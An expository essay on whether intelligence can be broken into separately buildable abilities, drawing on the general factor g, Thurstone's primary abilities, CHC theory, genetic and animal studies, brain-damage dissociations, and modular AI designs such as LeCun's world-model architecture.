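# Whether intelligence can be broken down into abilities that can be built, such as prediction, planning and reasoning

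## What the question asks

People argued about whether intelligence is one capacity or many long before computers existed. The argument became practical in August 1955, when four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to run a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their request gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so exactly "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They listed seven problems to work on: programming computers well, language, networks of artificial neurons, the efficiency of calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and randomness as a source of creativity. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on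 "one or more of these problems" in two months.

The phrase "one or more" suggests that the problems can be worked on separately. If researchers can make progress on abstraction without working on the other six problems, then intelligence can be divided into parts, at least by someone who wants to build it. The conjecture itself does not imply this. Every feature of intelligence might have a precise description, and all the descriptions might turn out to be of the same machinery, in which case nobody could build abstraction without also building language. The proposal contains no argument against this possibility. It also does not define intelligence, which Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes to its purpose of raising money. On his account, early researchers managed without a definition by treating intelligence as whatever specific capability they were working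 on, such as reasoning or language use. Nguyen does not define the word either, but he lists commonly acknowledged features of intelligence, including planning, prediction and reasoning.

### Three senses of "broken down"

The claim that intelligence can be broken down has at least three meanings. One is about scores, that a person or system can do well on one kind of test without doing well on another. Another is about function, that the work of intelligence can be described as distinct jobs, such as predicting and choosing. A third is about mechanism, that the brain or the machine has parts that someone could build, remove or replace one at a time.

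Physical fitness shows how these can differ, because there is little doubt about which organs are involved. *Endurance tests capture complementary dimensions of physical performance* (Kellner, Mašek and colleagues, 2026) reports how 157 men and 29 women, all first-year students at a military university, performed on tests of running, rowing, cycling, jumping, throwing, pull-ups, agility and grip. Most of the results rose and fell together. In a reduced set of eight tests, a single statistical dimension accounted for 36.6% of the variation among the men and 42.9% among the women. Yet among the men, grip strength had a correlation of only 0.10 with the distance covered in a 12-minute run, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Among the women the correlation was 0.61, though 29 people is a small group. Fitness is therefore partly decomposable in scores, to a degree that seems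 to depend on who takes the tests.

Grip and running are separate abilities in the men's scores, but they share some of their mechanism. The same heart supplies blood to the forearm and the leg, so a surgeon could not remove it and leave the grip intact. Separate mechanisms can also contribute to a single score. Surgeons can replace the heart or the lungs without replacing the other, but a 12-minute run uses both and gives one result. Functions can also be distinct when they share a mechanism. Bringing oxygen to a muscle and carrying carbon dioxide away from it are two jobs, but the same blood does both. A physiologist can therefore answer yes to the question about function and no to the question about mechanism without contradicting herself.

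Arguments about intelligence go wrong when someone treats a table of correlations as evidence about parts of the brain, or assumes that each job, such as prediction or planning, has its own component. Brains and machines may also differ in mechanism, so an engineer could build separate parts for jobs that the same brain tissue does in people.

### Prediction, planning and reasoning

Suppose a driver has to cross a town. The motorway takes 30 minutes when it is clear and 70 when there is a jam, and she thinks there is a 25% chance of a jam. The back road takes 42 minutes nine times in ten and 52 minutes otherwise. Prediction means assigning probabilities to what one will observe, so she has already made a prediction by estimating these chances.

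Planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. The motorway takes on average 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40 minutes, and the back road 0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 52 = 43 minutes. If the driver wants the shortest average trip, she takes the motorway. But suppose she has a train to catch in 60 minutes. She would miss it one time in four on the motorway and never on the back road, so she should take the back road. Her plan changes because her goal does, while her predictions stay the same. This is about the best reason there is for calling prediction and planning separate tasks.

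Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps, each of which follows from earlier ones or has their support. The driver remembers that there is a football match tonight. On match nights the police close a lane of the motorway. With a lane closed, the motorway jams about half the time. So the chance of a jam tonight is nearer 50% than 25%, the motorway now averages 50 minutes, and the back road is the better choice even with no train to catch. (The two routes break even when the chance of a jam is 32.5%.)

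The three definitions overlap. Planning includes prediction, and comparing the two averages took a series of steps, so it counts as reasoning too. The driver's behaviour also doesn't show what is going on in her head. Someone who has commuted along this route for ten years may take the back road on match nights out of habit, without calculating any percentages. A convincing description of the jobs therefore leaves open what mechanism performs them.

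The Dartmouth organisers already had a version of this picture. Their proposal's seven headings include neither prediction nor planning, but the individual research plans that McCarthy and colleagues attached to it describe both. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM borrowed from the psychologist Kenneth Craik the idea that the brain builds little engines that simulate its surroundings. A person facing a problem runs the engine to predict the result of a proposed action, compares that result with the goal, and acts if they match. Marvin Minsky wanted a machine that would form an internal model of its environment and explore solutions in the model before acting. Researchers today would call the predicting part a "world model" and the process of trying out sequences of moves "search". In Rochester's sketch, the engine is separate from the rule for acting, so an engineer could in principle improve one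 and keep the other.

The organisers were vaguer about reasoning. They speculated that people think largely by "manipulating words according to rules of reasoning" and rules for guessing, but conceded that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out an example.

### Correlation and the general factor

Psychologists had come at the matter fifty years earlier from the side of scores. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two tests correlate at 0.56, people who score one standard deviation above average on the first will score, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above average on the second. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread. On IQ tests it is 15 points, so 15 points above average on one test would go with about 8 points above average on the other.)

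In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how boys at a preparatory school performed in six areas: classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling two nearly identical tones apart. All fifteen correlations between these areas were positive, from 0.40 between tone discrimination and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Researchers have since found the same pattern across many tests and populations, and call it the positive manifold.

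Spearman explained this by proposing that all these activities draw, to different degrees, on something they have in common. Factor analysis, the family of methods that grew out of this idea, accounts for many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions. Suppose three tests share only one such dimension, and their correlations with it, called loadings, are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Because nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

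An analyst works backwards, from correlations to loadings. The square of the first loading is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, which gives 0.8 again. The square of each loading is the share of that test's variation that the common dimension, called the general factor or *g*, accounts for. The shares here are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. The rest of the variation is specific to each test or is measurement error. The average in this invented example is close to that for real tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the typical share for the first principal component of human test scores, which is closely related to the general factor but computed somewhat differently.

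Three tests are too few to show that the one-factor account is right, since three correlations will nearly always yield three loadings. Four tests allow a check, because if they share one common factor, then r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2. For Spearman's four school subjects, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. In a school of 33 boys, chance alone could easily produce these differences.

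Spearman's samples were too small to support some of his conclusions. He held that what the school subjects have in common is identical with what the different senses have in common, because the correlation between the two averaged 1.00 after he corrected it for measurement error. That average includes values of 1.01 and 1.04, which are impossible for a true correlation and suggest how rough the corrections were. He did say that his law needed much more evidence, and he found an exception to it himself. Two Latin exercises had something in common that two French exercises only partly shared, and the overlap between the pairs was 74%, not 100%. Later psychologists accounted for such clusters by placing broader and narrower abilities beneath *g*, as Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory does.

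### A summary or a cause

Spearman wrote that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in parentheses leave open whether there is one function or several, which is the question here, and he deliberately kept the nature of the function out of the paper. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in a table of scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity inside the head that makes the scores correlate. Nearly everybody accepts the regularity, but the capacity is a further hypothesis, and anyone who proposes to build general intelligence as one thing needs something like it to be true.

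Positive correlations between tests cannot settle whether the general factor, *g*, has a single cause, because they would look much the same either way. Suppose three tests each draw equally on ten independent mental processes. Each pair of tests has four processes in common, each test has two of its own, and no process serves all three. Every pair of tests will then correlate at 0.40, and factor analysis will return a general factor with a loading of about 0.63 on each test, even though no single process corresponds to it. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* summarises a theory of this kind, process overlap theory, which holds that tests correlate because the processes behind them overlap, while no one process is necessary for every item.

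Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, gave nine tasks to 101 young adults on about 100 days each. If *g* were a quantity inside each person that rose and fell from day to day, someone who did better than usual on one task should also do better than usual on the others that day. They found *g* to be much less prominent within persons than between them, and the pattern of correlations varied from one person to the next. The usual table of correlations, which compares people with one another, is therefore a poor guide to how abilities are related within any one person.

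A defender of causal *g* can still reply that genes differ between people but do not change from day to day, as Schmiedek and colleagues themselves point out. A cause of that sort could produce a strong general factor between people and hardly any within them. Why the scores covary is still a "mystery", as *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* puts it.

### How current AI systems are made

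The machines in question today are mostly large language models. Each is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers train rather than assemble from a predictor, a planner and a reasoner. They first train it on text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.61 if the network gave the right token a 20% chance and 0.69 if it gave 50%. The procedure runs over trillions of tokens.

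Reinforcement learning comes next. Human raters or an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, score the model's answers, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Krakauer places the basic form, with human feedback, in the years up to early 2023. In the period he dates from September 2024, models write out a chain of intermediate steps and use extra computation before they answer.

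Developers surround the model with a harness, which is software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The harness runs the searches or calculations specified in the model's output and adds the results to the model's input.

The harness is decomposable in mechanism because people built it from separate parts, so a developer can remove the calculator and leave the rest running. It is harder to tell whether the network is. Developers first train it to make predictions, in the same sense as the driver's percentages, and whatever planning or reasoning it does uses the same set of numbers. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to find out whether it contains parts that could be removed separately. Testers often run the network and the harness together, so a high score in arithmetic may be due more to a calculator program than to the network that called it.

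## The case for one general ability

Arthur Jensen, a psychologist at Berkeley, saw the open question about *g* as whether it is real outside the tests and the statistics, and he thought it was (Jensen, 1986). The correlations cannot settle this alone, so the case for a real *g* also relies on which tests load most heavily on it, and on whether the same factor appears in other sets of tests, in people's genes and in other species.

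Gottfredson, in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, being able to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly. Reasoning and planning are in this definition, but as things that one capability does. She also held that all intelligence tests measure the same intelligence, whether they use words and numbers or only shapes. The *Wall Street Journal* printed her statement in December 1994 with 52 signatories. Gottfredson had invited 131 academics, of whom 100 replied in time and 48 declined to sign. Seven of those said that the statement did not represent the mainstream, and four disputed the concept of general intelligence itself. (She wrote it during the row over the book *The Bell Curve*, and it makes claims about racial groups that are far more contested. The claim about generality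 does not depend on them.)

Jensen (1994) wanted psychologists to drop the word "intelligence" because they had failed for nearly a century to agree on what it meant. He compared it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Psychologists do at least agree on a procedure for finding the general factor.

### What the high-loading tests share

Jensen observed that the tests that load heavily on *g* are not set apart from the others by any particular piece of knowledge or skill, as they would be if *g* were one. In his encyclopedia entry *General Intelligence Factor*, he cites Spearman's principle of "the indifference of the indicator", which holds that it does not matter which sense a test uses, or what knowledge or skill it calls on, so long as it requires fairly complex mental work. The tests with the highest loadings require people to see relationships, grasp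 concepts, reason abstractly or solve unfamiliar problems.

Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, give the loadings on *g* of 42 tests taken by the same group of adults. The highest, 0.85, was for working out how people in a family tree are related. Three vocabulary tests came next, at 0.81 or 0.82, and a test of fractions, decimals and square roots had 0.75. Tracing a path through a grid of dots had the lowest, 0.31. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores that *g* accounts for, which was 72% in the family-tree test and only 10% in the dot test. Tests with similar material could have very different loadings. Finding a picture identical to a given one had a loading of 0.32, while working out how a folded piece of paper would look unfolded had 0.68, though both use shapes and no words. Similarly, in *Horn & Cattell (1966)* (2025), a reanalysis of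 scores from 297 people, the reasoning tests load highly on *g* and the speeded tests less so.

Vocabulary is an awkward case for Jensen. Choosing a synonym takes very little complex work, yet the vocabulary tests had higher loadings than the 0.67 of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract pattern reasoning. Jensen would presumably answer that people did the complex work earlier, when they inferred what the words meant. In the encyclopedia entry, he follows Raymond Cattell in treating vocabulary as a product of people applying their ability to learn new things to particular subjects. That may be right, but it weakens the test of the theory, because one can explain a high loading by either the work a task requires now or the work it took to prepare for it.

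A better check is to keep the kind of task constant and make it harder. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reviews studies that roughly do this. Children's IQ was unrelated to how well they learned which picture would earn a reward. Success at learning up to ten arbitrary pairs of words, such as "cat" and "pie", correlates positively with *g*, and success at learning three responses to each cue word correlates more strongly, although not every study agrees.

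In a summary of his book *The g Factor*, reprinted with a commentary in Ingber's *Statistical mechanics of neocortical interactions* (2000), Jensen argued that nobody can describe *g* in terms of a test's content, the skills it requires or even the cognitive processes involved. He concluded that *g* is a biological property of the brain, rather than a cognitive ability, and that it makes scores on very different tasks correlate. On this view, *g* does not belong on a list of abilities with memory and language, because it is closer to a quality of the brain tissue they all use.

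The first half of this claim is well supported, since the loadings do cut across subject matter. The second half is much less certain, because complex tasks may load highly by using more of the brain's many processes, and so sharing more of them with other tasks. Jensen himself describes such an account, by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in the encyclopedia entry.

Jensen also argues against treating abilities as separate. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone proposed a set of primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, number and spatial visualisation. His analysis found no general factor because, as Jensen points out, its mathematics ruled one out. When analysts allow the primary abilities to correlate, they do, and the general factor reappears. No one has managed to write a test that measures only one primary ability. According to Jensen, the purest tests measure one such ability plus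 *g*, and *g* usually accounts for more of the differences in scores.

### Different batteries, the same factor

Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that Cattell and John Horn argued against general intelligence partly because they believed a different selection of tests would produce a different *g*. One would expect this if *g* were just an average of whatever tests a psychologist chose.

Johnson and colleagues tested it on 436 adults, aged 18 to 79, from a study of twins who had grown up apart. The group included 128 twin pairs, many of their spouses, and other relatives and friends. Over a week of assessments, they took three batteries designed by different people for different purposes. The Comprehensive Ability Battery provided 14 short tests emphasizing inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge. The Hawaii Battery, with a few additions, provided 17, most of them non-verbal. The Wechsler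 Adult Intelligence Scale provided 11, in which people mostly give their own answers rather than choosing from a list. No task appeared in more than one battery.

For each battery, the researchers found a few group factors, such as memory or spatial ability, then extracted a general factor (*g*) from the correlations between them. The three general factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with one *g* for all three batteries fitted the data about as well as a model with three. The fit was much worse when the researchers left out the group factors and linked every test directly to its battery's *g*. They warn against treating the variation that *g* leaves unexplained as noise.

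These correlations are between estimated factors, from which the model has removed measurement error and whatever is specific to each test, so the IQ scores people get from two batteries will agree less closely. The result is still more informative than earlier demonstrations that *g* is stable, in which researchers analysed one set of tests by several methods. Johnson and colleagues note that using one set of tests more or less guarantees agreement, because any two weighted averages of many positively correlated tests will be nearly identical if all the weights are positive. Their own three factors came from different tests, so agreement was not guaranteed.

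Johnson, Jan te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the exercise in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with 500 Dutch seamen, who were close in age and had a somewhat narrow range of ability. The seamen had taken five test batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity but few of language. The correlations between the batteries' general factors were all at least 0.95, except for those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. That test consists of four very similar matrix puzzles, so its general factor probably includes skill at that particular kind of puzzle. The choice of tests therefore makes little difference to the general factor only if the battery is varied.

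The correlation is slightly weaker for school subjects. Kaufman (2012) compared a general factor from cognitive tests with one from academic achievement tests and found an average correlation of 0.83, ranging from 0.77 to 0.94 and generally higher at older ages. The two factors overlap greatly but are not identical, whereas Gottfredson's claim that the tests "all measure the same intelligence" would be nearly true of the adult batteries.

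The battery studies refute the idea that *g* is just a product of which tests someone picked. They don't exclude Thomson's explanation, because two batteries that each sampled broadly from the same large pool of processes would also produce matching general factors.

### The genetic overlap

Genes could explain why *g* is strong between people and weak within them, but only if the same genes affect many different abilities.

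de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, looked for such an overlap in UK Biobank, a large health study whose participants were mostly between 40 and 70 when they joined. Seven short cognitive tests were available, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people for each. The researchers started from millions of places in the genome where people's DNA differs, and estimated for each one whether people with a given variant score slightly higher on each test. Two tests have a high genetic correlation if the variants that go with better scores on one also tend to go with better scores on the other. The last step was to run a factor analysis on these genetic correlations, much as one would on ordinary test scores.

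All 21 genetic correlations were positive. They averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the scores themselves. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average, but the share differed enormously from test to test:

| Test | What people did | Share of genetic variance due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Trail making | Tapped numbers and letters alternately, in order | 95% |
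| Tower | Worked out how many moves would rearrange a set of hoops | 73% |
| Symbol digit | Matched numbers to shapes against the clock | 69% |
| Matrices | Chose the missing piece of a pattern | 68% |
| Verbal-numerical reasoning | Solved short problems with words and numbers | 51% |
| Memory | Found pairs of hidden cards | 42% |
| Reaction time | Pressed a button when two cards matched | 9% |

These percentages are shares of the genetic variance, which is only part of the differences in scores. The 95% for trail making does not mean that genes determine 95% of how well people do at it.

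Reaction time is at the bottom, as Jensen would expect of such a simple task. But if complexity determines the order, it is harder to explain why trail making is so far above verbal-numerical reasoning. De la Fuente and colleagues also found 30 places in the genome associated with the general factor, and 24 where the pattern of associations did not fit a cause acting through that factor. Three places were in both groups, and the researchers regard them as probable false discoveries for *g*.

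A separate study of 6,950 people in Scotland, who took four other tests including vocabulary and story recall, found the same broad pattern, with genetic correlations averaging 0.52. Everyone in the UK Biobank analysis was of European ancestry and lived in the United Kingdom, so the result may not apply to other populations. With only one test for each broad ability, the researchers also could not separate, for example, genes for memory in general from genes for remembering where cards are.

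This is probably the best evidence that *g* is more than a product of schooling or test-taking habits. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the genes work through one mechanism.

### Other animals

A general factor in animals would strengthen the case, because differences in schooling or in understanding written instructions could not explain it. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of such a factor in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds, typically accounting for about 40% of the variation in performance. Flaim and Blaisdell describe several experiments in which mice took five learning tasks. Performance was positively correlated across all of them, and the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variation.

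These percentages are close to the human ones, but they make the general factor in animals look stronger than it is, because the first principal component accounts for a larger share of the variation when there are fewer tasks. If *k* tasks all correlate with one another at *r*, its share is (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*. With five tasks, a correlation of 0.25 gives 40%, and even five unrelated tasks would give 20%. With 42 tests, as in the Minnesota twin study, the same correlation would give only 27%.

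It is better to compare the correlations directly. Poirier (2020) pooled 555 correlations in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Poirier calls this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. But the average is not far below the 0.23 among the UK Biobank scores, which came from short tests, some of them not very reliable.

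The main weakness is that the tasks may be too alike. Many of them mainly test whether an animal can learn which cue leads to food. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* points out that animals good at this kind of learning would then do well on the whole battery without having any general ability. Samples also tend to be small and uniform. Flaim and Blaisdell tried to address these weaknesses by testing 22 pigeons on four tasks: learning picture pairs, adapting when the rewarded colour changed, remembering a colour over a delay, and reacting quickly. The correlations were not all positive. When the researchers excluded reaction time, which mixed the time to decide with the time to move, every remaining measure loaded positively on the first component. But the loading for picture pairs was only 0.16 by the end of training, and two of the four remaining measures came from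 the same memory task.

### What an engineer should expect

Suppose *g* has a single cause, and someone finds a way to raise *g* by one standard deviation without changing anything else. People's scores on the family-tree test should then rise by 0.85 standard deviations, and on the dot test by 0.31. Every ability would improve, and those that need the most complex work would improve most. Practising the dot test, by contrast, would make people better at tracing dots but not at reading family trees.

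If this also holds for machines, a developer should find it hard to improve planning or reasoning alone. Most of what makes a system better at planning would also make it better at reasoning and prediction, so the three should improve together. There would also be no general-intelligence component to build. On Jensen's account, the developer would instead need to improve a property of the whole system, perhaps its size or how efficiently it processes information.

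It would count against this view if a system became excellent at complex mathematics while staying poor at equally complex work with language. Adding a calculator to a weak system would not, since a calculator improves a narrow skill, as practice does.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* stresses, however, that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one member of it is. If everyone had exactly the same memory, for example, memory would not contribute to the differences between people's scores, so factor analysis would not reveal it. Yet a machine built without memory would fail most of the tests. Predicting from *g* in people that a machine's abilities will rise together therefore requires the further assumption that machines differ from one another in the same sort of way as people do.

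## The case for separate abilities that can be built one by one

An engineer who wants to build planning without building everything else needs planning to be separable from other abilities. Many psychologists think abilities are separable, and they start from the same positive correlations as Jensen. Thurstone recalls in his autobiographical essay, *L. L. Thurstone*, that researchers had argued for a quarter of a century over whether such correlations supported one general factor. He asked instead how many factors were needed to account for the correlations, and checked in each study whether any of those factors was general.

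Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. Spearman's check for a single factor requires three products of these correlations to be equal. Here they are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, so one factor cannot explain the correlations. Two factors can, if verbal and spatial ability correlate at 0.5. Thurstone realised that Spearman's check was the simplest case of a standard problem in matrix algebra, and that the same mathematics could test for two or more factors.

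In 1934 Thurstone gave 57 tests to 240 volunteers, and in 1938 he published a list of "primary mental abilities" based on their scores. *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (Thurstone and Thurstone, 1941) describes a larger study that followed. He and his wife, Thelma Gwinn Thurstone, had teachers in Chicago give sixty tests to 1,154 eighth-grade children, and analysed the 710 complete sets of scores. Six abilities seemed clear to them: verbal comprehension, word fluency, spatial ability, number, memorising, and induction, which is finding the rule behind a set of examples.

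This method showed that two tests of synonyms measure different abilities, which few people would have guessed. In one, the children ticked the word that meant the same as a given word. In the other, they wrote three synonyms for an easy adjective. Ticking synonyms had a loading of 0.68 on verbal comprehension and almost none on word fluency, while writing them had a loading of 0.51 on fluency and almost none on comprehension.

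Thurstone came to accept a general factor because his primary abilities correlated with one another. In the invented example, this factor would explain the 0.5 correlation between verbal and spatial ability. If both abilities depend on it equally, it accounts for 30% of the variation in each test, and verbal or spatial ability accounts for another 30%. Jensen (1984) treats the general factor as Spearman's *g*. The Thurstones wrote only that it may be, and they still wanted schools to give each child a profile of six scores, because two children with the same average can be very different. Thurstone (1944), in *Second-order factors*, suggested that factors of this kind might reconcile the rival theories of intelligence.

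### Fluid, crystallised and the rest

Raymond Cattell, who had worked with both Spearman and Thurstone, divided general ability into fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about problems where existing knowledge is of little help, and crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge and the skill to apply it. His student John Horn added further broad abilities.

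In 1993 John Carroll published a re-analysis of more than 460 sets of test scores. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that the data came from studies published between 1925 and 1987 in 19 countries, with South Africa the only one in Africa. According to *Giftedness*, Carroll arranged abilities in three layers, with over 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle, including fluid and crystallised intelligence, and *g* at the top.

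Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines this scheme with Cattell and Horn's. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how Richard Woodcock, who designed intelligence tests, got Horn and Carroll to accept the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons. Despite the label, the three men never agreed about the top layer, *g*, though they broadly agreed about the middle one. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction that matched nothing in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, but he also wrote that it might be "merely a mathematical artifact".

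Critics have called the evidence for CHC circular, because test developers used the theory to design one family of tests and then used the scores to confirm the theory. McGrew, who worked on those tests, replies that a later analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. That is a good result, but it is not fully independent of the theory, since CHC now guides the design of most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time.

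*More Than "Just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the fluid factor is statistically indistinguishable from *g*, which makes it harder to treat the broad abilities as separate. Reasoning about new problems would then be the general ability itself rather than one of several abilities. But vocabulary tests, which measure crystallised ability, also have high *g* loadings, and these would need another explanation. Cattell's idea that a large vocabulary reflects past reasoning would explain them, but Sarraf and colleagues describe direct support for it as limited, and the most thorough test they know of, from 2004, found evidence against it.

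### What patients can lose and keep

Scores from healthy people show at most that abilities vary somewhat independently. Brain damage can provide more evidence about mechanism. If a patient loses ability A and keeps ability B, the two may be separate, or A may just be harder and so fail first. If another patient loses B and keeps A, difficulty cannot explain both cases. Neuropsychologists call this pair of cases a double dissociation.

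In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hardly form lasting memories of what happened to him. Yet Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and he could still repeat a short string of digits. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a man with the opposite problem, who could repeat only one or two digits but learned normally over the long term. Holding a few items in mind and forming lasting memories therefore seem to depend on different parts of the brain.

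Language and reasoning can also be impaired separately. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The men could not reliably tell a sentence about a man killing a lion from one about a lion killing a man, but they could solve subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered, and sums with brackets. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson draw on such patients to argue that most reasoning does not need language. Conversely, some people with marked intellectual disabilities speak fluently. This evidence counts against the Dartmouth organisers' guess that people think largely by manipulating words.

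The patients show that reasoning can survive the loss of language, but not that it can be built without language. All three men had used language for decades before they lost it, and may have learned to reason partly through it. A double dissociation also does not guarantee that two abilities depend on separate parts. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a simulated neural network that had no separate components for concrete and abstract words, and he could still make either kind of word more impaired than the other.

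One of Howard Gardner's criteria for an intelligence was that brain damage could impair it in isolation. His *Frames of Mind* (1983) proposed seven intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence, and he later added an eighth. His theory has much less support than CHC because he chose the list by judgement, weighing several kinds of evidence, and claimed that the intelligences are largely independent. When Beth Visser and colleagues (2006) gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight, the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests mostly shared a strong general factor. The musical and bodily tests were less related to that factor, but they also depend on the senses and on motor skill. These results are consistent with CHC, which predicts correlations between abilities.

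### Architectures

Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, later made an engineering case for separate abilities in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he described a mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on Add, which calls on Find, Get and Put, and Get in turn calls on agents that grasp and move, though none of these agents understands towers. Minsky thought the power of intelligence comes from this variety of agents, not from any single principle.

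Cognitive architectures turned the idea into running programs. In Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, a working memory holds the current situation, and if-then rules propose and compare possible next steps. When the rules cannot settle on one, the program makes resolving the impasse a subgoal and stores the outcome as a new rule. John Anderson's ACT-R has separate modules for vision, movement, goals and memory for facts. Each module places one small piece of information at a time in a buffer, and a central rule system reads the buffers and applies one rule per step. Anderson's group has also matched modules to brain regions, so ACT-R is also a claim about the mechanisms of human thought.

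The most discussed recent design is by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes six modules:

| Module | Job |
|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task at hand |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts future states |
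| Cost | Computes one number for how bad a state is |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions |
| Short-term memory | Keeps track of states and their costs |

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. The configurator sets up the other modules for this task. Perception turns the camera image into a description of the scene, leaving out the wallpaper. The actor proposes three movements, and the world model predicts the state of the scene after each one. The cost module scores the predicted states at, say, 4, 5 and 3, for a total of 12. The scores are high because the arm would pass close to a glass. The actor alters the movements to lower the total, and finds a path around the glass that scores 4, 2 and 1, or 7 in all. The robot makes only the first movement, then looks again and repeats the process. Memory stores the states and their scores for later training.

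LeCun requires every module to be differentiable, which means that one can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output. The system can therefore trace the cost back through the world model to the movements and work out which adjustment would lower the cost, so the actor does not have to find the better path by trial and error. Control engineers have used much the same loop since the 1950s. LeCun's version is new in that the system learns both the world model and part of the cost.

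The cost module has a hard-wired component that scores immediate discomfort, such as a collision or a low battery, and a critic that learns to predict future discomfort. LeCun does not let training change the hard-wired component, so that the machine's basic drives cannot drift. The design puts goals and predictions in separate components, as in the example of the driver crossing town.

Planning like this is slow and occupies the whole system. LeCun therefore adds a policy module that learns from the results of planning until it can produce a good action directly, much as a commuter takes the back road out of habit. Soar's stored rules serve much the same purpose.

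LeCun's modules perform functions that every subject requires, such as prediction and evaluation, whereas Thurstone's number and spatial abilities are tied to particular kinds of subject matter. LeCun also supposes that there is only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. If machines of this design differed mainly in the quality of their world models, those that did well on one task would tend to do well on others, and their scores would show a general factor. A strong *g* is therefore compatible with a mechanism made of replaceable parts.

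### What world models have achieved

LeCun regards building a world model as the main obstacle. Nobody can predict every detail of a scene, and most details do not matter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the leaves on the trees. LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder summarises a stretch of video, another summarises what comes next, and a predictor learns to get from the first summary to the second without reconstructing the video. Such a system could make its predictions perfect by giving every clip the same summary, but they would then be useless, so training also favours summaries that keep as much information about the clip as possible.

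*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports the largest test of this idea that LeCun's collaborators at Meta have described in detail so far. They trained a model on over a million hours of internet video, so it watched actions without controlling any of them. The model then correctly identified the movement in short clips 77.3% of the time. On the harder task of predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, its top five guesses included the right action about 40% of the time, which beat earlier models built for the task.

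The researchers next trained a version that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, using less than 62 hours of robot video, or under one hour for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video. Robot arms in two laboratories then used it to pick up and put down objects by planning towards a picture of the desired result. *World Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the system had no task-specific training and no reward. This is good evidence that a machine can acquire most of its predictive ability before it learns to act. However, picking up and placing an object is a small part of what people mean by planning.

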